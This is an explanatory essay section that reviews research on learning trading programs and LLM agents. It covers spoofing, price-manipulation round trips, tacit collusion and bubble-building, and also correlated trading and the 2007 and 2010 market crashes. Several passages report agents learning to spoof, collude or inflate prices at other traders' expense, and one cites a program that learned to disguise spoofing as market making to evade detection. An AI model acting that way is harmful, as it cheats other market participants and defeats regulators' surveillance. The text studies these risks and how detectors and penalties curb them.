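*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled a trader choosing from a list of actions that already included manipulative purchases and sales, and specified how these would improve liquidity. When trading costs were equal, manipulation was among the best actions in most situations. It stopped being worthwhile when a fine raised its cost from 1 to about 4.5, but making it less likely to work did not eliminate it. Because the manipulative actions and their effect on liquidity were built in, the study is better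 evidence about the incentives to manipulate than about whether a trader would discover manipulation on its own.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm came up with a pump-and-dump by repeatedly keeping and varying the most successful strategies. The algorithm bought to raise the price, and simulated trend followers then raised it further, much as feedback traders do in De Long's model. The paper also cites *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Álvaro Cartea and colleagues (2023), on the risk that programs learn to move prices artificially when nobody intended it.

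Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, usually to make other traders think demand or supply is greater than it is. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) gave a Q-learning program only ordinary actions. It could buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the current price, cancel or refresh its offers, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each message to the exchange. The simulated market also had 1,000 slower traders and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the orders in the order book.

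The program trained for ten simulated days. With offers of 1,500 shares, it then made about $121,000 a day on average, while a version that could not place offers and cancel them made about $400. Byrd had trained a detector on a hand-written spoofing program to score trading from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). The learning program scored 0.76 on average across the order sizes, and a deliberate spoofer scored 0.84.

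With offers of 2,500 shares, the program made about $62,000 a day, while the ten fast traders together lost about $7 million. Nearly all of that went to the slower traders, whom the fast ones had probably been exploiting. The program's reward did not include the harm its spoofing did to the fast traders or the benefit to the slower ones. However, the fast traders followed fixed rules and kept falling for the same trick. Real firms that lost so much would change their programs or stop trading.

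### A learned round trip

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a profitable round trip without cancelling orders or relying on other traders' mistakes. Their market uses the same formulas as the worked example, with random price movements added. They set θ at 0.0001, κ at 0.0003 and δ at 0.1, so an order ten times as large has only about 1.26 times the lasting impact. The program could buy or sell up to 15 units at a time over 21 periods, but had to finish holding none.

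The program's only inputs were its holdings, the time and the price. One neural network chose the orders, and a second corrected the first using estimates of the reward those orders would bring. After 500 practice runs, the program had settled on buying for 20 periods and selling everything in the last.

The researchers compared it with two plans that used full knowledge of the market: the best they could find by numerical search, and the best that used only two trading speeds. They also tested a statistical method that was given the right formulas but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from simulated orders. The table shows average profit per round trip, in ten-thousandths of the model's price unit. An asterisk marks a profit that chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. The researchers reported statistical significance differently for the statistical method, so its rows have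 no asterisks.

| Method | Low volatility (0.002) | Medium (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning program, 500 practice runs | 5* | 5* | 11 |
| Best plan found, market fully known | 23* | 25 | 48 |
| Best two-speed plan, market fully known | 13* | 14 | 32 |
| Statistical method, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Statistical method, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |

With the same amount of data, the learning program did better than the statistical method at every level of volatility. At medium volatility, it did better even when the statistical method had ten times as much data. At low volatility, the statistical method earned more when it had data from 5,000 orders. In noisier markets, the statistical method's estimates were often poor, and a trading plan based on wrong estimates can be very expensive.

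The high-volatility column matters most for real trading, because the researchers based it on the price of Microsoft shares in April 2018. No method in that column made a profit distinguishable from luck. The randomness doesn't reduce the expected profit, but it makes it very hard to detect. If the best plan earns about 0.0024 per round trip, as the two calmer markets suggest, a trader would need about 52,000 round trips to be reasonably sure that it works. At 0.39 of a trading day each, these would take around 80 years. As in the bond example, a simulator would help only if it had the right impact curve.

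The experiment is also weaker evidence of discovery than it first appears. The reward the researchers describe adds the value of each purchase to the program's score, although in reality a purchase costs money. This pushes the program towards buying, and when the researchers reversed the sign, it sold first instead. It then had to close the position because the rules required it to end with no holdings, so it mainly had to learn how much to trade in each period. Under the paper's formula, the best plan is to buy evenly for 20 periods and sell at the end. This earns about 0.0005, which is what the program made in the two calmer markets.

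*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) describes a slower strategy. The simulation placed one trading program among 20,000 retail traders who tended to buy after prices had risen. An evolutionary search adjusted the program's neural network to increase its return over 2,000 trading days. The program learned a repeating cycle of buying for about 26 days, pushing the price up for 38, selling for 130 and waiting for 28.

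The program made 38 per cent on average, or about 4 per cent a year, which is a modest return. While pushing the price up, it bought and sold at the same time. This is called wash trading, and the researchers had assumed that it raises the price. When they removed that effect, the cycles continued and the program earned slightly more. In a simplified mathematical version of the market, the cycles continued without any trend followers, but disappeared when the researchers replaced square-root impact with linear impact. At its peak, the program held nearly 15 per cent of the shares. Most large stock markets require investors to disclose a stake of that size, which would warn other traders.

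### The shape of real market impact

Both experiments depend on curved impact, and good evidence suggests that real impact is curved. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024), a complete survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, supports an exponent of one half for all stocks. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports the same exponent for Apple shares.

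However, the square-root law describes how far the price moves, on average, while an investor executes a large order in pieces, whereas Huberman and Stanzl's result concerns lasting impact. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which also uses Tokyo data, reports that the impact of each piece fades with the square root of time, so half as much remains after four times as long. The experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues uses an impact curve with an exponent of 0.1 and impact that never fades, which is much more favourable to manipulation.

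If price impact faded so that half of any gap between the price and 100 closed before each new order, the ten orders in the worked example would lose about 24 instead of making 8. Another pattern of trading might still be profitable, depending on how the impact fades. Round trips can be profitable in some models with square-root impact but not in others.

The way large investors trade is another reason for doubt. In the worked example with square-root impact, someone with eight units to sell at a starting price of 108 would get 840 by selling two lots of four, but only 832 by selling one unit at a time. Real institutions usually split large sales into many small pieces, which would waste money if lasting impact worked as it does in the example.

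### Rivals and forced sellers

The simulated markets contain no rivals who learn to exploit the program. In the worked example, suppose another trader recognises the pattern and sells four units short just before the program starts to sell. With square-root impact, this lowers the price from 108 to 106. The program now gets only 824 for its eight units and loses 8. The rival sold at 106 and can buy back at 104 once the program has finished. This earns the rival a profit of 8 at the program's expense and a good reason to look for the same pattern again.

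To do this, the rival has to guess when the buying will stop, which would be harder if the program varied its timing. A rival who sold short too early would lose money as the price kept rising. Rivals might also buy, as the speculators in De Long's model do, if they expect trend followers to buy later. Several learning programs could also create a bubble together.

A fund's lenders or its own rules may force it to sell when prices fall below a certain level. *Optimal attacks* shows that a market can pass Huberman and Stanzl's test and still allow profitable round trips if today's price forces others to trade later. The funds that ran short of cash in the earlier bond example were forced sellers. A program that pushed the price down far enough to trigger their sales could then buy from them at low prices, whatever the shape of its own market impact. This seems a more plausible way to profit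 from instability than the pure round trip, because it needs only one large group of traders with predictable obligations.

### Whether surveillance would catch it

In tests on about 522,000 simulated sequences of 20 order messages each, Byrd's detector missed only one case of spoofing and raised only 36 false alarms. However, it had trained on sequences from the same simulator, and it could see which trader had placed each order, information that exchanges have but public market data do not include. Byrd also cites a 2020 study by Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman in which a spoofing program learned to disguise its orders as market making.

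Byrd also used the detector during training. In one version, the program's reward for a profitable sale was the profit multiplied by one minus the spoofing score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.8 counted as $200. In another, the score reduced the chance that the program would choose a suspicious action. Each version earned about a third of the spoofing program's profit, and its average score fell below 0.1. A firm could therefore remove much of the incentive to spoof and still use a learning program.

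A round trip made of genuine orders would be harder to detect, because the program cancels nothing, makes no false statements, and might leave records similar to those of a fund that bought shares and then changed its mind. Investigators could look for traders who repeatedly move a price and end with no holdings, but market makers also buy and sell all day and often finish with very little. Byrd's detector also needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to prevent, which a firm can supply for spoofing but not for a strategy that nobody has thought of yet.

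## Coordination between algorithms without agreement

Rivals can copy a program that profits by moving prices, or bet against it. That competition should remove much of the profit, unless the rivals all learn to compete less aggressively. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep their profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. In the strict sense of the term, each rival holds back because the others would retaliate if it didn't.

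A cartel gets the same result by agreement. Two other kinds of behaviour can look like collusion from outside. An informed trader may place small orders because large ones would move the price against it, whatever its rivals do. A poorly trained program may trade too little because it has underestimated what larger orders earn. Observers often can't distinguish these cases by looking at prices and profits. An experimenter can, by forcing one trader to trade more aggressively on the same information, or one shop to cut its price.

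| | Is there an agreement? | Do rivals retaliate against boldness? | Does boldness pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | Yes | Yes | Not if the others notice |
| Tacit collusion | No | Yes | No |
| Independent caution | No | No | No, the trader is already doing its best |
| Failure to learn | No | No | Yes |

### What holding back is worth

Kyle's 1985 model, described earlier, can also include several informed traders. Suppose N of them know what an asset is worth and trade once. The value typically differs from what the market expects by $1, and the noise traders typically buy or sell one unit on balance ("typically" means one standard deviation). If the informed traders compete, then:

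share of the variance in value that trading reveals = N / (N + 1)

combined profit = √N / (N + 1)

Four traders acting as one behave like a single trader, so N is 1 for them.

| | Four competing traders | The same four acting as one |
|---|---|---|
| Units they buy if the asset is worth $1 more than expected | 2 | 1 |
| Average rise in the price | $0.80 | $0.50 |
| Share of the variance revealed | 4/5 | 1/2 |
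| Combined profit | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The four earn a quarter more by acting as one than they would by competing, at the noise traders' expense. This is what collusion is worth to them, but it doesn't show that collusion can last. Suppose they share the profit equally, 0.125 each, and one of them secretly places the order that maximises its own profit. It buys 0.625 units instead of 0.25 and makes 0.195, while the others make only 0.078 each. If everyone then competed, each would earn 0.1 a round, 0.025 less than by colluding. About three rounds of this retaliation would cancel the cheat's gain.

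The others would also have to notice the cheating. The cheat's extra buying raises the price by about $0.69 instead of $0.50, but noise traders alone typically move it up or down by $0.50.

### Programs that learn to punish

The best-known evidence that programs can learn to retaliate comes from pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) audited programs of this kind, which earned 86 per cent of the extra profit a full cartel would have earned. When one program cut its price, its rival made a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first program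 lost money as a result.

A shop can see its rival's price, but a trader usually sees only the market price that everyone's orders produce. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs could collude when that price was their only information about each other's orders. They extended Kyle's model to a repeated market, in which each period has a new asset that pays out when the period ends. Two Q-learning programs act as speculators and are given the payout's value in advance, while noise traders place random orders.

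The researchers also added investors who ignore news altogether. These investors buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above:

units they buy = −ξ × (price − average value)

In the main experiments ξ (xi) is 500, so these investors buy 500 units for every dollar the price falls below average. The market maker tries to avoid a large holding and to set a price close to the asset's value. With so many of these investors in the market, avoiding a large holding takes priority, and each unit bought moves the price by about 1/500 of a dollar.

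The speculators' only inputs are the current value and the previous period's value and price. Dou and colleagues compared their profits with two theoretical benchmarks. In the competitive one, each speculator does the best it can against the other, and in the cartel one, they maximise their joint profit. The measure of collusion is:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

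A Δ of 0 means full competition and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel. With very little noise trading, Δ averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, but each program earned only roughly 10 per cent more than under competition, or about 54 per period.

To find out how the programs coordinated, the researchers added a surprise noise order after training that moved the price against them. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual order did not change what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all made both programs trade much more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount each time, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that. This matches Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 theory, in which firms that can't observe each other treat a large price move as a sign of cheating and compete fiercely for a while.

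The researchers also forced one program to trade more aggressively for one period. It earned more at first, but then both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the previous price from the inputs, the programs could no longer react to it and Δ fell to zero, which is good evidence that retaliation was sustaining the profits.

The programs learn this without any concept of a rival. By the model's formulas, each earns about 55 per period if both hold back and 49 if both trade hard. If only one trades hard, it earns 61 and the other earns 46. Early in training, when both choose at random, trading hard earns more on average, so both learn to do it at first.

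The Q-value for trading hard after a calm period then starts to fall, because both programs trade hard in the next period. If later profits count for 5 per cent less with each period, competing for ever is worth 49 / 0.05 = 980. Trading hard once against a rival that holds back, and competing from then on, is worth 61 + 0.95 × 980 = 992. Holding back for ever is worth 55 / 0.05 = 1,100. The programs rarely update the Q-value for holding back, so it stays roughly where random exploration left it. Once the Q-value for trading hard drops below it, both programs switch to holding back, and the profits they earn reinforce that choice.

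### Where punishment cannot work

Dou and colleagues proved that rational traders cannot sustain this kind of collusion if there is a lot of noise trading, because the noise hides cheating. They also proved that it cannot be sustained if prices are efficient, meaning that the market maker mainly tries to match the price to the asset's value. This second result is less obvious, because it holds even when noise is low.

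Kyle's original model shows why. Speculators have to keep their orders small enough to hide among those of the noise traders. If noise trading halves, speculators halve their orders, and the market maker moves the price twice as far for each unit. The noise traders therefore still move the price by $0.50, and cheating is as hard to detect as before. Punishment becomes possible only if many investors trade without regard to news, since speculators can then place large orders without giving themselves away.

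Even with ξ at 500, nearly all runs ended in punishment strategies only when noise was very low. That share fell as noise rose, starting when the noise traders' typical order was about 1 per cent of the speculators' combined orders. Few busy markets are likely to have so little noise trading. Tran and Yu's trading experiments used a market closer to Kyle's, without the investors who ignore news. Their Q-learners did not retaliate at ordinary noise levels. With low noise they retaliated weakly, and cheating was still profitable.

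### Caution learned from bad luck

Δ was lowest at moderate levels of noise and rose again when noise was high, even though the programs had stopped punishing each other. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively, it earned more and the other did not respond. They attribute the rise to what they call over-pruning, in which a program gives up on aggressive orders after a few bad results.

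Suppose a bold order either makes $35 or loses $25, depending on the noise traders, and earns $5 on average. A cautious order earns $4 on average and varies less. The program's estimates start out correct, its learning rate α is 0.1, and later profits don't matter. After one loss on the bold order, its estimate falls to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−25) = $2. The cautious order now looks better, so the program switches to it and the mistaken $2 stays in the table. If the bold order had made $35, its estimate would have risen to $8. The program would then have kept using it, and further results would have brought the estimate back towards $5. Only unlucky results therefore leave lasting errors, and these are largest for bold orders because their results vary most.

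Each program would earn more by trading more boldly on its own, but both earn more when neither does. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and the kind sustained by punishment collusion through "artificial intelligence". They define collusion by behaviour, requiring profits above the competitive level and a chance for each trader to gain in the short run at the others' expense. Under the strict test in the table at the start of this section, however, over-pruning is a failure to learn.

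In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the finance columnist Aaron Brown (2025) counted 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the paper, although there was no agreement, communication or intent according to its abstract. He asked how there could be secret agreements without agreements. For the punishing programs, this objection is mostly about vocabulary, because economists have studied collusion without agreement for decades and these programs do restrain each other. His objection is stronger for the over-pruning programs, because "collusion" suggests that they act together when each has made the same mistake separately.

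The difference matters in practice because mistakes are easier to fix. With a learning rate of 0.1, Δ in the noisy market was 0.8 or 0.9, but with a rate of 0.001 it was only 0.1 or 0.2. Tran and Yu found that they could remove the bias by also updating the estimates for orders the program had not placed. A trading firm could do something similar by calculating from its records what a larger order would have earned, and it would have a strong incentive to do so because its program is missing out on profit.

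Market makers may collude too. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (2023), Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo had Q-learning programs quote prices to customers who might be better informed. The programs learned to limit losses to informed customers but charged more than the competitive price. The mark-up shrank as the number of market makers grew, and tended to be smaller when the programs were more exposed to informed customers.

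### Who pays, and whether the market becomes unstable

Both forms of collusion made the simulated market less liquid and left prices further from the asset's value. In the low-noise market with two speculators, the price would move about 67 per cent of the way to that value after news under competition, compared with about 58 per cent at a Δ of 0.75.

Who lost money depended on the level of noise. When it was low, the investors who ignored news lost about 108 per period to the two speculators, and the noise traders broke even. When it was high, those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Most of these losses would have happened without collusion, since informed speculators profit from less informed traders even when they compete with each other. Collusion accounted for only about 10 of the 108 lost in the low-noise market.

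None of this destabilises a market by itself. When speculators hold back, prices move too little in response to news rather than too much. The drop in liquidity is more worrying because it leaves the market less able to absorb a large order. Still, the first paper is mainly evidence that learning programs can overcharge other traders.

### Different programs, better rivals and slow learning

In most of the experiments, the two speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, which could make coordination unusually easy. Dou and colleagues tested this by giving them learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. In the low-noise market, Δ stayed between about 0.3 and 0.8 for every combination, so coordination doesn't require identical settings. But the programs still had the same inputs and learned in the same way. Real firms may differ much more, although those that buy from the same supplier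 or build on the same model may not. Tran and Yu cite a 2026 study by Jussi Keppo and colleagues in which LLM agents colluded less when they differed from each other.

A better trader is more likely to disrupt collusion that arises from over-pruning. In the noisy market, Dou and colleagues compared programs that learned fast and crudely (α = 0.1) with programs that learned slowly and accurately (α = 0.001). Each cell of the table gives the first program's Δ, then the second's.

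| | Second program crude | Second program accurate |
|---|---|---|
| First program crude | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1.2 |
| First program accurate | 1.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2 |

A program earns more by being accurate, whatever its rival does, but if both are accurate, most of the collusive profit disappears. The researchers reply that programs allowed to choose their own learning rates can settle on crude ones, because both programs earn more when both are crude. But people usually choose a trading program's settings, and a firm that sees its rival using a crude program has an obvious reason to build an accurate one. Tran and Yu also cite a 2024 pricing study in which programs that learned with neural networks behaved more competitively than those that used tables.

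Newcomers who are no better than the existing traders can also weaken collusion. In the low-noise market, as the number of speculators rose from four to nine, Δ fell, the market became more liquid, and prices moved closer to value.

Slow learning is perhaps the most serious practical objection. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If each period lasted one day, as when trading an option on the day it expires, even 20 million would take about 79,000 years. At one period per second during US stock market hours, settling would take between about three and 8,500 years. The programs counted as settled only once their strategies had not changed for a million periods, so collusion may have begun earlier. But they also tried each order size about 1.3 million times at random, which would be very expensive with real money.

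Firms could instead train their programs in simulators, as they might for the manipulation strategies discussed earlier. A program trained against copies of itself would then have to collude with rivals that other firms had trained separately. Dou and colleagues' main experiments don't show whether such collusion is possible, because their programs traded with the same rivals they had learned alongside.

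### Building a bubble together

The programs in the first paper react to the recent past but do not plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a second paper by the same three economists, gives the speculators a planning module that predicts how their trades today will change the market later. It also adds positive-feedback traders, like those in De Long's model, and other traders who have a limited ability to bet against mispricing.

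When feedback trading was strong, the programs learned to make money by creating a bubble. If an asset's value rose, they bought together and pushed the price up further than the news justified. The feedback traders bought in response to the rising price. The programs then sold together to these traders and brought the price back to the asset's value, in what Goldstein (2026) calls a "crash-like reversal". They could also drive the price too low and then buy.

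This is harder to sustain than holding back. Suppose two programs each hold ten units of an asset that is worth $110 but trades at $120, and each unit they sell lowers the price by 50 cents. If they sell all 20 units together, they get an average of $115 a unit, or $1,150 each. If one sells its ten units just before the other, it gets $1,175 and the other gets $1,125. The bigger the bubble, the more a program can gain by selling early, but if the bubble never gets big, there is little future profit to withhold as punishment from a program that does so.

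The programs dealt with both problems by learning a more elaborate set of price triggers, without communicating. This is the collusion result most relevant to whether AI traders could destabilise a market, because the learned strategy itself amplifies price swings. It also shows that greater capability can make the problem worse, since the bubble strategy appeared only when the programs could plan. In the first paper's noisy market, by contrast, more accurate learning mostly removed the collusion.

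The result holds only if trend followers keep buying after repeated losses and the traders who see that the price is too high lack the money to correct it. A firm with enough capital and a program that recognised the pattern could sell just before the others, as in the example.

Traders may also push prices up together when none of them has any reason to cheat. Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Handshake*, model a market maker and a trader who both own some of the asset and try to increase the value of their portfolios at current prices. The expected gain for each is:

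expected gain = κ × price × units held

κ (kappa) is the average percentage change in price that the two programs' trading causes. Suppose the price is $100 and each program holds ten units. Half the trades are purchases, which raise the price by 2 per cent, and half are sales, which lower it by 1 per cent. Then κ is 0.5 per cent, and each program gains $5 a round on paper. Both gain when κ is positive, so neither needs to threaten the other. Foscari and colleagues proved that two programs that improve their strategies in small steps, using a standard learning method, will reach lasting overpricing in finite time.

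However, these are paper profits, because nobody in the model would buy at the inflated price if both tried to sell everything. The model also rules out short selling, which would let sceptics bet against the overpricing. In practice, how firms reward their programs matters, because a program rewarded for the market value of its holdings can gain from inflating a price even if it never finds a buyer.

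### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues couldn't see which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as much more frequent adjustments. Profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software if they had local competitors, but not if they had none. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

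This pattern is hard to explain by better demand prediction alone, because a station without competitors would have benefited too. It suggests that the software weakened competition, but not necessarily that it learned to punish rivals for cutting prices. A program that instantly matches every price cut removes rivals' reason to cut, even if it follows a fixed rule. Petrol is also an unusually easy product to collude on, since each station has few competitors and everyone can see their prices.

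No comparable study of trading exists. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said high-frequency trading machines were already cooperating without human input, but his remark is not a measurement.

### Whether language models punish defectors

LLM agents may learn about collusion from descriptions of cartels and price wars in their training text, without needing millions of rounds of practice. Sara Fish and colleagues reported that LLM pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. In *Evaluating LLM agent collusion in double auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that LLM sellers colluded more when they could message each other, though agreeing on prices by message is closer to forming a cartel than to tacit collusion.

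Tran and Yu asked whether such agents enforce high prices or just happen to charge them. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to act more aggressively for one period, and compared its rival's next move with the rival's move in the original. Both versions used the same random numbers where possible, so that any difference came from the forced move. The table shows some of their results. In pricing, a response of 1 means the rival matched a cut in full. Even a firm that maximises only its current profit would match about 0.3 to 0.4 of the cut.

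| Agents | Outcome | Rival's response | Did boldness pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small LLM trained in pricing against a rival that copied its last price | Cartel-like profits | 0 | Yes |
| Small LLM trained in pricing against a rival that kept undercutting | Cartel-like profits | 1.00 | No in four of nine training runs |
| GPT-5.2, pricing without extra training | Cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions | 1.01 | Unclear |
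| GPT-5.5, trading without extra training | Close to competitive trading | None | Unclear |

The two small LLMs in the table started from the same model and ended up charging the same price, twice their cost. One had learned not to undercut a rival that copied its prices, but it never retaliated, so it could not deter a rival from undercutting it. The other matched price cuts, which enforced a high price only weakly. A rival could still profit from cuts of up to 5 per cent, but lost money on cuts of 20 per cent.

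No LLM learned by itself to start a price war, even when one would have stopped the rival from undercutting and earned the LLM more. The LLMs almost never tried it. In each training run, the small model started a price war 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to undercutting. Q-learners tried every price and learned to use price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience. With only as much experience as the LLM, they learned to do so in one run out of 50.

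None of the LLM traders punished a bolder rival unless instructed to. GPT-5.2 did retaliate in the pricing game, so language models may be able to learn to punish. Tran and Yu trained small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might try a wider range of strategies.

The agents' writing was a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and did retaliate, while other models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of theirs but never retaliated. Tran and Yu let traders running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, send messages to each other. Most of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader punished another for not cooperating. A regulator who searched the agents' messages for signs of collusion would therefore raise many false alarms.

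### Whether the results carry over to real markets

A standard worry about economic experiments is that people may behave differently in a laboratory than at work. Goldstein argues that this is much less of a problem with AI agents, because they don't distinguish between the two settings. He concludes that the simulations are "quite credible" as evidence about real markets.

That argument is reasonable for Q-learners, which receive only numbers as input, but less convincing for LLM agents, which may be able to tell from their instructions that they are in a simulation. More importantly, an agent that behaves the same way everywhere can still get different results in a different market. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, for example, the programs stopped punishing each other when noise trading increased.

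Tran and Yu trained a small model to trade against copies of itself, and it learned to order a number of units equal to the asset value stated in its prompt. In a thin market, this strategy looked almost perfectly competitive. In a deeper market, where the same order moved the price less, it looked like a cartel's and earned about 15 per cent more than competition would have. The model behaved the same way when it had no rival.

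Simulations can therefore show that collusion is possible and how it might work, but how well they predict its frequency depends on how closely the simulated market resembles a real one. Dou and colleagues are more cautious in their paper than Goldstein was in his speech, and describe the study as qualitative and "a proof-of-concept demonstration".

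## Correlated trading and sudden crashes

Correlated trading means that many traders buy or sell the same things at the same time, whatever the cause. The programs that learned to build bubbles together each reacted to prices the others had moved, but traders can also make the same trades without reacting to each other.

When traders decide independently, their orders largely cancel out. Suppose 100 traders each buy or sell one unit, with even odds. If they decide separately, purchases and sales typically differ by only about ten units. For N traders, the general formula is:

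typical net order = √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two traders' decisions, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Two traders comparing notes might not notice a correlation of 0.1, but it raises the typical net order the market has to absorb to 33 units, more than triple the size when ρ is 0. When ρ is 1, the typical net order is 100 units.

Shared news is the most harmless cause of correlated trading. If frost ruins a wheat crop, everyone who hears about it wants to buy, and the price ought to rise. Traders may also copy each other, which spreads the first trader's mistakes along with any insights. They may also use the same models or data. Two funds that train separate programs on the same price history can reach the same decision without either knowing the other exists. A fund that has borrowed money may have to sell because its lender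 wants repayment, even if its managers think the asset is cheap.

AI's most direct effect could be to increase copying and the use of shared models. Forced sales depend on debt, whether a person or an AI chose the investments. But funds that use similar models tend to hold similar assets, so one fund's forced sales can hurt the others.

### How one fund's sales force another to sell

In a hypothetical example, two funds each hold 10 million units of an asset priced at $100. Fund A has borrowed $800 million and Fund B $780 million, and their lenders allow debts of up to 80 per cent of the holding's value. Every million units sold lowers the price by $1.

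Bad news then takes the price to $98. Fund A's holding is now worth $980 million, so its debt is over the limit. It has to sell $80 million of the asset and use the proceeds to repay part of its loan, which leaves it owing $720 million against a holding of $900 million. Fund B is still within its limit at $98, but Fund A's sales push the price below $97.50, the point at which Fund B breaches its limit too.

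| Event | Units sold | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | | $98.00 |
| Fund A sells | 816,000 | $97.18 |
| Fund B sells | 130,000 | $97.05 |
| Fund A sells again | 358,000 | $96.70 |
| Fund B sells again | 200,000 | $96.50 |
| Both continue in ever smaller amounts | about 1.1 million | about $95.40 |

The news caused $2 of the fall and the forced sales caused the other $2.60. If Fund B had borrowed nothing, the price would have settled at about $96.70. If the market had been half as liquid, so that a million units moved the price by $2, each fund's sales would have grown from one round to the next. The selling would have stopped only when new buyers arrived or a fund had nothing left to sell.

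Nobody in this example is trying to profit from the fall, and it can happen without AI. A profit objective could still make the loop more likely, because a program rewarded only for its returns has reason to borrow up to the limit whenever it expects the asset to earn more than the interest on the loan. Any fall in the asset's price would then put the fund over its limit.

### The quantitative funds of August 2007

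Something close to this happened in the week of 6 August 2007, when several hedge funds that chose shares by statistical rules lost large sums, although the US share market as a whole ended the week slightly higher. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost about 30 per cent, and Goldman and outside investors put in $3 billion to support it.

Such funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold short those rated as expensive, so that a general rise or fall in the market would not affect them much. If one fund closes its positions, it sells the shares it owns and buys back those it sold short. This pushes the price of the former down and the latter up, so every other fund with similar positions loses on both.

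The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which each day bought the previous day's losing shares and sold the winning ones short. They assumed that for every dollar of its own money, a fund bought $4 of shares and sold $4 short.

| Day | Simulated return |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −11.3% |
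| Thursday 9 August | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 August | +23.7% |

A fund that held its positions until Friday evening would have lost about 7 per cent over the four days, while one that had to close them on Thursday would have lost 25 per cent and missed the rebound. Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages, and set off sales by other funds. The speed of the recovery supports this, since bad news about the companies would have kept prices down.

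This episode is probably the closest precedent for the worry about AI models that resemble each other. The funds competed and guarded their methods, but many had learned from the same research and price data. The episode is also a reason not to expect too much damage, because the losses fell mainly on the funds and their investors.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reproduces the executive summary.

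Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 that afternoon in New York, offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Reuters later identified the company as Waddell & Reed (Fortune, 2015).

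Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the minute before, "without regard to price or time". The rule in effect treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But fast traders who bought from the program quickly resold to each other, and those resales counted as trading too. If each contract it sold changed hands 12 times within a minute, that alone would make the program sell more in the next minute, because 9 per cent of 12 is more than 1. This sale took 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts of a similar-sized earlier sale took the company more than five hours, when it used people as well as programs that considered price and time.

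| New York time | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls about 3%; high-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses trading for five seconds, with buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts left |
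| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price steadies and then recovers |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |

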